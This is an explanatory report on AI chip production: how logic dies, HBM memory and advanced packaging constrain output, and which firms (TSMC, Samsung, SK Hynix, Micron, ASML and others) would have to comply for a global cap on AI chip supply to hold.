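# How many firms would have to comply to cap the global supply of AI chips

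## What goes into an AI chip and what a supply cap would limit

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind; Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. A developer's supply of these chips limits how large a model it can train and how many people can use the model, so some proposals for slowing or controlling AI would cap how many AI chips, or how much computing power in new chips, firms may make in a given period. The number of firms that must comply for such a production cap to hold depends on how chips are made, because very few companies can perform some of the steps.

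### From design to server

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, own no factories. They pay a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others, to produce them. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, designing a chip takes thousands of engineers years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. New AI chips typically appear every one or two years.

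The foundry prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, in a factory called a fab. Most current AI chips need an advanced node, a manufacturing process of the 5-nanometre class or finer. Patterns that fine require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The finished wafer is covered in logic dies, the pieces of silicon that will do the computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies at advanced nodes pass their tests, and large dies fail more often.

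Other factories produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Designers keep adding more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, its H200 has 141 and its B300 has 288. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts memory at about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024.

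Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM closely enough to work as one chip. In CoWoS, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's version, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with shorter, denser wiring than conventional packaging can provide. Errors at this stage are expensive because a failed package ruins the dies and memory inside it, but 95 to 99 percent of packages made with the mature form of CoWoS work.

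After final tests, the chip goes to a server maker, which mounts it with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Epoch AI puts the four largest US designers' spending on chip components in 2025 at roughly $53 billion, which excludes all of these server costs. A delivered chip may wait some time before a data centre switches it on.

The sequence takes months. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The memory has to be on hand when packaging begins, so it must also be ready at least 8 weeks before the chip ships. A later Epoch AI methodology uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14, but it counts from when the foundry completes the wafer, which probably explains much of the difference.

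### Why a single scarce part sets the total

Nobody can sell an AI chip that lacks its memory, or a set of dies and memory stacks that no one has packaged. Each chip needs all three inputs in fixed amounts, so the scarcest one decides how many chips come out:

output = min(logic supply / logic per chip, HBM supply / HBM per chip, packaging supply / packaging per chip)

Here "min" means the smallest of the three results. For example, a hypothetical chip might need two logic dies, eight memory stacks and one place on a packaging line.

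| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per chip | Chips this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 240,000 | 2 | 120,000 |
| HBM stacks | 640,000 | 8 | 80,000 |
| Packaging places | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

If the supply of memory stacks limits output to 80,000 AI chips a month, doubling the supply of logic dies adds nothing. A memory maker that withdraws half the stacks cuts output to 40,000, even if foundries and packagers keep running as before. A packager with a fifth of packaging capacity could close without reducing output, provided the others could still package 80,000 chips. Size alone does not give a firm power over total output. A chokepoint firm is one whose refusal to supply would cut AI chip output substantially because others could not soon replace it. Whether a firm qualifies depends partly on how much spare capacity its step of production has.

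The scarcest input to AI chips changes over time. According to Epoch AI, the four largest US designers used 98 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity, the designers' share fell to around 85 percent for the rest of 2025, and memory became the scarce input instead. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become scarcer as the next generation of chips moves to a finer process. If governments negotiated a cap around today's scarcest input, another input could be scarcer by the time the cap took effect.

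Epoch AI found that the same four designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM (by value) and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Phones, PCs and networking chips took most of the rest. AI designers can get more wafers by outbidding those customers, without waiting for new fabs. So the "logic supply" in the formula has to include every wafer that foundries could switch to AI chips, which is far more than AI chips use now.

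The amount of each input per chip can also change. To convert chips into wafers, Epoch AI divides the number of chips by the product of dies per wafer, the share of dies that work, and the share of packages that work. With invented values of 60 dies, 70 percent and 95 percent, and one die per chip, a wafer yields about 40 chips. If the foundry raises its die yield to 80 percent, the same wafer yields about 46. Memory per chip can vary even more, since the HBM in one B300 would equip three H100s. A limit on inputs would therefore limit output only approximately, and firms under pressure would have good reason to get more chips from the same inputs.

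### What a cap would count

A cap can be set at any level. A cap of zero is a halt, which is easy to define because any new chip is a breach, but it would end the firms' entire AI business. Under a cap above zero, firms can keep selling chips, possibly at higher prices, but somebody has to measure output and divide up the quota. A cap above zero can also allow for some production by firms that refuse to join. If the cap is 100 chips and outsiders make 10, members can accept a limit of 90 and the total still holds. Under a halt, members already make nothing, so they can't offset what outsiders produce.

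A cap also needs a unit. Counting chips is simple, but AI chips vary widely in power, so the usual measure is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The H20, which Nvidia cut down for sale in China, counts as about 0.15. In Epoch AI's sales table, 139,117 H20s come to 20,807 H100-equivalents.

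A cap on the number of chips would push designers towards more powerful chips, and they are already moving that way. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65 percent more than in the second quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. A cap on total computing power would account for such increases, though not completely, because H100-equivalents are based on chips' listed specifications. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit computing power, a difference that a cap in H100-equivalents would have missed.

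In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate in 2023 was roughly sixfold, and Epoch AI cautions that the recent figures may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. The entries for the third quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's table, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Two years of 2.5-fold growth would bring that to about 8.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. This extrapolation could easily be off by a few million, but it is the right order of magnitude, and it is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025.

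At this pace of growth, even a cap that looks mild would be severe. If governments froze output at its present level, the computing power produced would be 60 percent below the current trend after one year and 84 percent below it after two.

A production cap would have much less effect on the total computing capacity in use, because it limits new chips and leaves every installed chip running. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact lifetime is disputed. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so more than 60 percent of the total was under a year old. If firms kept adding the same amount of capacity each year and retired none, the total would grow by a further 62 percent in the first year, 38 percent in the second and 28 percent in the third. A cap at that level would therefore slow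 the growth in capacity, and even a complete halt in production would only stop it. Reducing capacity below today's level would require another policy for the chips already in data centres.

### Why parts act in months and tools in years

A cap can limit either the parts that go into each chip or the machines that make those parts. Every chip needs its own dies, memory and packaging. Shipments end about 8 weeks after the packagers stop, once the chips already in packaging have shipped, or about 16 weeks after the foundries stop.

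Stockpiles would somewhat delay the effect of refusing to supply parts. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, counting all its products at manufacturing cost. Reuters reported that around 700,000 finished H200 chips were in stock at the end of 2025, a figure that Epoch AI uses in its own estimates. At the production rate extrapolated above, those chips amount to only about a week of world output. A designer that expected a cap would presumably hoard more, especially memory, which it can buy before it has dies to go with it. Even so, the refusal would take effect within months.

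Unlike the inputs that go into each chip, tools are not used up in production. A lithography machine keeps printing wafers for years if someone services it. Refusing to sell new machines prevents expansion, and because the most advanced fabs take years to build, as the OECD notes, much of the effect would fall on factories that have not opened yet. Meanwhile, foundries could switch their existing machines from phone chips to AI dies.

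Stopping sales of packaging tools would still have a large effect over a longer period. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. If every maker of packaging tools had stopped selling at the end of 2023, TSMC would have lost no capacity at first, but by the end of 2025 it would have had about a fifth of its actual capacity. This ignores tools already on order and any gains from running the old lines harder.

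### Hold-out supply and the minimum set of firms

Some firms would stay outside a cap, either because their governments refused to join or because nobody asked them. Hold-out supply is the number of AI chips that these firms could still produce. The minimum set of firms is the smallest group whose compliance keeps hold-out supply under a stated share of current output. To comply, a firm must also refuse to serve hold-outs, so a packager that respects its own quota but sells packaging to a hold-out does not count as compliant.

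Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world makes 100 AI chips and hold-outs can make at most 10 without breaking the cap. Three foundries make enough logic dies for 70, 25 and 5 chips. Three memory makers supply enough for 50, 30 and 20. Two packagers handle 95 and 5. If the larger packager complies, hold-outs can finish only 5 chips, however many dies and memory stacks they buy, so the minimum set is one firm. If that packager's government will not cooperate, either the two larger foundries or all three memory makers must comply.

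Under the formula, combining firms from different steps never reduces the number of firms needed. Hold-outs need every input, so the cap holds once any one input is scarce enough outside the cap, and controlling half the supply of two inputs doesn't give full control of either. But a cap that relies on one step fails if one firm there defects. Adding firms from a second step requires more than the minimum number of firms but gives the cap a backup.

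It is harder to count the firms a cap would need in logic than in memory or packaging, because foundries could switch capacity from other products to AI chips. The four largest US designers need only about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers. A foundry outside the cap that made 10 percent of those wafers could therefore, in principle, supply more than 80 percent of the dies these designers use if it dropped all its other customers, far more than the tenth of current AI output that its market share suggests. It would have to win over designers and adapt their chips to its process, and the chips would still need memory and packaging. AI already takes nearly all the supply of those two inputs, so a supplier's market share is a much better guide to what it could provide to hold-outs.

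The smallest set of firms that would have to comply also depends on how long the cap has to last. A group large enough to maintain the cap for one year may be too small to maintain it for five, because a firm outside the group has a strong incentive to build its own packaging line if it loses its packager.

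## The firms that make logic dies, memory and packages

Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic dies at advanced nodes, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, while Intel, Samsung and a few specialist packaging firms each do far less. Because Samsung makes both logic dies and HBM, five companies supply nearly all the advanced logic and HBM made outside China. A cap would depend far more on some of these five than on others.

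### TSMC's two market shares

TrendForce, a market research firm, ranks foundries by revenue from all the chips they make for customers, including the cheap, older kinds used in cars and household appliances. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of that revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4 percent, according to *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (Evertiq, 2026). *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that TSMC's revenue rose another 16 percent in the third quarter, to $46.72 billion.

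For AI chips, TSMC's share at advanced nodes matters more, and Epoch AI puts it at about 90 percent. This figure is uncertain because the analysts who estimated it may have included 7-nanometre capacity, which is too old for most current AI chips. Epoch AI therefore runs its model of chip components with shares of 85, 90 and 95 percent.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough check. In the third quarter, 69 percent of its wafer revenue came from processes of the 5-nanometre class or finer, according to the October earnings call transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. If the same proportion applied to all its revenue in the second quarter, TSMC earned about $28 billion at advanced nodes. Samsung's foundry business earned $3.3 billion from all its processes, old and new. TSMC's share of the combined total would be close to 90 percent, and higher if much of Samsung's revenue came from older chips. The check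 leaves out Intel, which is missing from TrendForce's top ten because it makes nearly all its chips for itself.

The remaining 5 to 15 percent is still a large number of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 976,000 wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in the last quarter of 2025. If TSMC's share was within Epoch AI's range, all other firms together made roughly 50,000 to 170,000. Most of those wafers probably became phone and PC processors, but a firm that refused to comply could use its wafers for AI dies instead.

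Logic production is becoming more concentrated. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, TSMC's share of foundry revenue edged up from 72.3 percent, while Samsung's fell from 6.5 percent despite slightly higher sales. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. It expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 and plans to open four more 3-nanometre fabs by the end of 2028. In the meantime, it is converting some of its 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October that he did not intend to leave business to others.

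TSMC may end up managing a planned rival, Elon Musk's Terafab chip factory project. TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. Wei said that several kinds of partnership were possible but that TSMC would have to run the plant. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reported that people in the supply chain thought TSMC asserted its bargaining power more openly on the October call than it had before.

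### What Samsung and Intel can make

TSMC's lead is partly due to timing. AI chips are moving from 4 to 3 nanometres, and in April 2026 TrendForce judged that Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nanometres, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Designers also fix most chip designs one to three years in advance, and a design for one foundry's process needs substantial rework before another foundry can make it. TrendForce called the result a "temporary single-supplier dynamic". If TSMC refused to make a chip, the chip's designer would probably need at least a year, and possibly three, to get an equivalent from Samsung or Intel.

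Samsung's advanced orders in 2026 include base dies for HBM, the logic dies at the bottom of each memory stack. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract, which Musk identified as an order for Tesla's AI6 chip. The AI6 is meant mainly for cars and robots, but Tesla also hopes to use it for training.

Groq, a smaller customer, may be more important for the design of a cap. In 2023 the chip designer chose Samsung's 4-nanometre process for its next chip. Groq's chips run models but do not train them, and they keep the model's data in memory on the logic die, so they need neither HBM nor packaging like CoWoS. The drawback is that operators have to spread a large model over hundreds of chips. A cap on logic dies would cover chips of this type, but a cap that worked only through memory or packaging would not.

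Intel makes its own PC and server processors at advanced nodes but has struggled to win outside customers. It had TSMC make Gaudi 3, the AI accelerator it launched in 2024. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company, plans to start volume production at 2 nanometres in 2027 and would be a fourth supplier, though a new fab usually takes a long time to reach good yields.

If Samsung refused to comply, it could weaken the cap out of proportion to its 5.9 percent share. It is the only one of the five companies with a business at every step, so in principle it could make complete AI chips without buying logic dies, memory or packaging from another firm. Intel would still have to buy HBM, and SK Hynix and Micron would need another firm to make the logic dies.

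### Three HBM makers, and no settled order among them

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The total of 101 percent is presumably due to rounding. In the first quarter, their shares were 58, 21 and 21 percent.

These shares come from Counterpoint Research, and another analyst's figures differ considerably. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reported that the investment firm Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33 percent, and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11 percent, which would put Samsung in the lead. Those growth rates imply that Bernstein's second-quarter estimates were about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, whereas Counterpoint had SK Hynix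 about 50 percent ahead that quarter.

Both estimates are uncertain because the suppliers do not consistently publish their HBM revenue, so analysts have to infer it. Bernstein used South Korean export statistics, attributing HBM exports from one province to Samsung and those from two others to SK Hynix. The true split in the second quarter could be anywhere between roughly even and three to two.

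The number of firms that would have to comply with a cap depends little on which firm leads the HBM market. Counterpoint puts Micron's share at 18 percent. The bank UBS forecasts that in 2027 Samsung will have 41 percent of the market and SK Hynix 39 percent, measured in memory capacity, which leaves about a fifth for Micron and any other suppliers. If the cap would fail once non-complying firms supplied more than a tenth of current HBM, Micron alone could break it on either set of figures, so all three firms would have to comply. Supply is becoming more evenly divided among the three but has not yet spread to a fourth firm outside China.

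### Why a fourth HBM maker is unlikely soon

An HBM stack consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, on top of a base die, so a newcomer would first need to make very good DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 87 percent of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Three Taiwanese makers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, together had about 3 percent, and much of the rest probably belongs to China's CXMT. The Taiwanese makers are growing fast by selling the older types of DRAM that the big three are leaving behind, which does little to prepare them for HBM.

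The newcomer would then have to stack the dies, connect them vertically and persuade a chip designer that the result works. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that SK Hynix, the market leader, had trouble getting the data signals right in HBM4, the newest generation, which delayed its customer's approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. A company with no record in HBM would probably take much longer.

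Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out, and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. If buyers respond to a shortage this severe by financing an incumbent, a fourth supplier is unlikely to appear without government help. A cap might change that, because a designer that could no longer buy HBM at any price would have a much stronger reason to pay for a new maker.

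HBM brought in only about 12 percent of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14 percent of SK Hynix's in the third quarter, based on a comparison of Bernstein's estimates with TrendForce's. While SK Hynix waited for approval of its HBM4, it moved some capacity to ordinary server and mobile memory. This cost it little in 2026. Counterpoint found that ordinary DRAM prices rose far more than HBM prices in the second quarter, and that SK Hynix lost ground in the overall DRAM market because it sold relatively more HBM, according to 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*. At prices like these, a memory maker could accept a limit on HBM without losing much money.

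The same flexibility would help a memory maker that stayed outside a cap. It could switch DRAM lines to HBM and raise its HBM output well above the present level. This would take longer than a foundry's switch from phone chips to AI dies, because the memory maker would need more stacking equipment and its customers would have to approve the new supply. Still, its current share of HBM is only a starting point for estimating what it could supply.

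### TSMC's packaging capacity

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the available numbers come from analysts and its equipment suppliers. TSMC had planned 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026, but by July its suppliers expected more than 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). That would be about nine times its capacity three years earlier.

Further growth is less certain. The suppliers described 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 as a low target, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts 260,000 only in 2028. Forecasts for 2026 turned out too low, which is a reason to take the higher figures seriously, but all of these figures assume that TSMC gets its tools on time. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reported in July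 that TSMC had still not divided its orders among equipment makers, who need at least seven to nine months to deliver.

This expansion has not met demand. Packaging was less scarce in late 2025, but in July 2026 Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when an analyst asked him about competition from Intel (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, CoWoS and both of TSMC's most advanced logic processes were in short supply (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC has reportedly considered raising CoWoS prices by 20 percent, which would be hard for a firm with serious competitors.

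### Who else can package an AI chip

Intel has the best-known alternative, called EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges instead of placing one large interposer under all the dies. Samsung has its own side-by-side packaging, which it can sell together with its logic and memory. The other candidates are contractors that assemble and test chips for other firms. The largest is ASE, which owns SPIL, followed by Amkor. AsiaAI.FYI reported in September that Nvidia and the cloud companies were looking to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, for extra capacity.

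Reliable volume figures are much scarcer for these companies than for TSMC. Epoch AI considers CoWoS capacity "essentially controlled by TSMC", and in its data almost all high-end AI chips of 2024 and 2025 used CoWoS, so the alternatives must have been small until recently. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027, partly because TSMC's excess orders will go to other firms. It evidently thinks those firms will handle meaningful volumes by then.

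TSMC's competitors could matter to a cap without coming close to TSMC in size. If TSMC packages 130,000 wafers a month, they would need the equivalent of about 14,000 to reach a tenth of the total. TSMC had roughly that much capacity at the end of 2023, so it is a plausible size for a packaging business that several large companies are trying to build. If TSMC grows to 200,000, they would need about 22,000. Wafers are a poor unit for comparing Intel's output with TSMC's, though, because Intel's EMIB uses far less silicon than an interposer does.

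Competitors would still have to match TSMC's quality and package size. TSMC says that more than 98 percent of its CoWoS packages work (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). If only 90 percent of a competitor's packages worked, it would ruin at least five times as many. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he believed no other company could do so. He has an interest in saying this, but the continuing queue for CoWoS suggests that buyers do not yet regard the alternatives as equivalent.

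TSMC doesn't seem to mind competition in packaging. When asked in July about Intel's newer EMIB-T packaging technology, its management said that new packagers help TSMC sell more wafers as long as packaging is in short supply, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This makes sense because a chip packaged by Intel or Amkor usually still contains a TSMC die. Packaging is beginning to spread to more firms, while logic production is becoming more concentrated.

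This limits how much the new packagers could help hold-outs. If TSMC complied with a cap and refused to sell dies to anyone outside it, ASE and Amkor would have few dies to package unless Samsung or Intel supplied them. The new packagers would be a much bigger problem if a cap restricted only TSMC's packaging but not its die sales, because every new EMIB or Amkor line would then increase the number of chips made outside the cap.

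### Why designers are a weaker place to apply a cap

Governments could instead apply the cap to the companies that design AI chips. Nvidia is the obvious target, since its chips used more than three-quarters of the world's HBM by the end of 2025. Designers' data would also be very useful for a cap measured in computing power, because designers know exactly how many chips they sell and how powerful each one is, which a foundry may not.

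Limiting production through the chip designers would be less effective, mainly because other designers can use any capacity that one of them gives up. If Nvidia halved its orders, the fabs, memory lines and packaging lines would still be available to its competitors. TSMC already moves capacity between customers. In September Chen reported that TSMC was giving more 3-nanometre capacity to Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit. Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of CoWoS packaging capacity to grow in 2027 and Nvidia's to shrink, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Such changes can be quick when the other designer already has a chip in production, as the jump in Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 showed.

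There are also more designers than manufacturers. Besides Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI lists five designers outside China whose chips it does not yet track: Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq and SambaNova. Designing a chip costs far less than building the factories to make it, so a large cloud company that wanted to get around a limit on Nvidia could afford to design its own, and several already have.

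Deciding who designed a chip can be difficult. Google designs the TPU with Broadcom, which arranges its manufacture, and Amazon has used Marvell and Alchip in a similar way. Epoch AI counts the parts for these chips as Google's and Amazon's because those two companies deploy the chips. A regulator that counted the parts as Broadcom's and Marvell's would set very different quotas. If the rules were unclear, a company might move orders to whichever partner had quota left. A limit on TSMC's output avoids the problem because every wafer counts towards the same total, whoever ordered it.

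If Nvidia alone complied with a cap on designers, output might fall for several quarters, because existing competitors could not immediately take over all of its manufacturing capacity. For the effect to last longer, every significant designer would have to comply, including any founded later.

### The shares side by side

| Layer | Firms outside China | Share | Date | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
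| Logic, all processes, by foundry revenue | TSMC; Samsung | 72.5%; 5.9% | Q2 2026 | Concentrating | TrendForce, via Evertiq |
| Logic, advanced nodes, by capacity | TSMC; the rest mainly Samsung and Intel | About 90% (range 85–95%); about 10% | 2024–25 | Probably concentrating | Epoch AI |
| HBM, by revenue | SK Hynix; Samsung; Micron | 50%; 33%; 18% | Q2 2026 | Evening out among the same three | Counterpoint, via EconoTimes |
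| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC; then Intel, Samsung, ASE/SPIL and Amkor | Nearly all; small, no firm figure | 2025 | Starting to spread | Epoch AI |
| Chip design, by use of HBM and CoWoS | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon; at least five others | Over 90%; most of the rest | 2025 | Spreading | Epoch AI |

Most of these are shares of revenue, which can differ a lot from shares of volume. In September 2026 Samsung's HBM exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's. Bernstein took this as a sign that Samsung was doing well with its newest memory, though the report said it did not mean a fourfold difference in price. But if Samsung earned more for each unit of memory, its share of revenue would overstate the share of AI chips its memory could equip. Foundry revenue overstates TSMC's share of wafers, because its 3-nanometre wafers sell for around $20,000 each,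 far more than wafers made with older processes. A regulator would need figures for wafers, memory capacity and packages, and the companies publish few of these.

Market shares do not show spare capacity. A firm with 10 percent of the market and half its lines idle could double its output within weeks, whereas a firm already at full capacity would have to wait for new tools. There was little spare capacity anywhere in 2026. TSMC had none at its 3- and 5-nanometre fabs in the second quarter, and the HBM makers were sold out. That would make a cap easier to enforce in its first months, because firms that refused to comply could make more AI chips only by taking capacity from other products.

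Market shares are also a poor measure of how fast buyers can change supplier, though changes in those shares offer a clue. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose by 12 points in a single quarter on Counterpoint's estimates, while no large foundry's share moved by even one point. HBM follows common standards, so a chip designer can approve memory from two or three makers for the same chip and buy from whichever can deliver. The designer can switch foundries that easily only if it has prepared the design for both. If one memory maker withdrew, its customers would turn to the other two almost at once, and only a shortage of capacity would stop them from replacing the lost supply. TSMC's customers would have to redesign their chips before Samsung or Intel could make them.

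## The firms that supply tools and materials

Chipmakers and packagers buy their machines and materials from other companies, some of which have less competition than TSMC does. ASML, for example, has no competitors in EUV lithography. Such a supplier could help enforce a production cap by refusing to serve any chipmaker that didn't comply. But chipmakers already own hundreds of working machines, which limits the effect of refusing to sell them new ones.

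### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a plate, called a photomask, onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. It then moves the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the standard formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

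Numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k1 covers the rest of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. For most EUV machines the figures are 13.5 nanometres and 0.33. If k1 is 0.3 in both cases, DUV can print features of about 43 nanometres and EUV about 12. (Node names such as "5-nanometre" are labels and no longer measure any feature.)

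Fabs can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times. China's SMIC apparently made its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Each extra exposure adds steps and chances for error, so advanced fabs use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the rest.

Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors made by the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. A laser from Trumpf, also German, hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the EUV light.

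The OECD notes that Nikon and Canon, the other two large makers of lithography machines, have not managed to bring EUV to market. ASML introduced its main line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one for high-volume production in 2018. A new competitor could learn from ASML's example, but it would need its own sources of mirrors and lasers, and Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, has an exclusive arrangement with ASML.

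### How many machines ASML sells, and to whom

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Four of the 48 were High NA machines, a newer type with a numerical aperture of 0.55. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Nordqvist reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) that ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years even with these increases, and was considering a larger expansion.

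All five of the main logic and HBM makers outside China depend on ASML for EUV machines, which cost more than $200 million each according to *The Geography of Compute*, an essay by rootnodes. Memory makers now use EUV for DRAM, so the essay's count of "three serious customers" is out of date, though it was roughly right when only TSMC, Samsung and Intel used EUV. Tom's Hardware reports that after Intel bought the first High NA machine designed for mass production, ASML assembled another at SK Hynix.

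ASML's sales figures by customer and country cover all its products, so they are only a rough guide to who buys its EUV machines. Its largest customer, presumably TSMC, accounted for 23.9 percent of sales in 2025, and its two largest together accounted for 38 percent. Customers in China accounted for 29.1 percent, but none of that was for new EUV machines, which ASML can't export to China, so its EUV sales must be considerably more concentrated than its total sales.

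### ASML's own suppliers

ASML gets about 80 percent of its materials from its 5,100 outside suppliers. Many parts, especially those for EUV machines, come from a single supplier because they are so specialised that paying two firms to develop them rarely makes economic sense.

Zeiss is the most important of these suppliers. It is ASML's only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and its capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build. ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce optics for a long period. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss unit that makes its optics. Trumpf's laser is similarly hard to replace.

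Countries outside a cap might also control some inputs. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which ASML needs for the magnets in its machines, and then suspended the restrictions until November 10, 2026. ASML reported no material effect on customers, but it had started preparing in early 2024. If a cap relied on ASML, a government that opposed the cap would have a reason to restrict such exports again.

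### The other toolmakers

Lithography is one step in a long cycle. Other machines deposit thin films on the wafer, coat it with photoresist, etch away unwanted material and clean off the residue. Lin collected suppliers' market shares from the Supply Chain Explorer, an online database of chip inputs. The data are from about 2021.

| Type of machine | Main suppliers | Their combined share | Left for others |
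|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 0% |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML | 91% | 9% (Nikon) |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, Screen | 96% | 4% |
| Plasma deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 91% | 9% |
| Electrochemical coating | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 100% | 0% |
| Tube-based deposition | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron | 84% | 16% |
| Etching conductors | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 84% | 16% (Tokyo Electron, Hitachi) |
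| Etching insulators | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | 96% | 4% |
| Electron-beam mask writing | JEOL, NuFlare | 91% | 9% |
| Wafer bonding | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | 96% | 4% |

Applied Materials and Lam Research are American, and Tokyo Electron and Screen are Japanese. An advanced fab needs machines from most of these companies, and several rows have no third supplier of significant size.

A large market share does not always give a supplier much power. Japanese firms have 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers, but Lin points out that these are relatively simple and that at least five other countries make them. If Japanese firms stopped selling them, firms in those countries could probably expand production. Etching machines are harder to make, but the Chinese company AMEC already makes them for some steps of TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

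Grouping suppliers by country can also mislead. Lin lists Mattson among the US firms that dominate rapid thermal processing, a form of brief, intense heating. A Chinese state-backed fund bought Mattson in 2016. A table of national shares would count it as a US firm, although its owner might not want it to comply.

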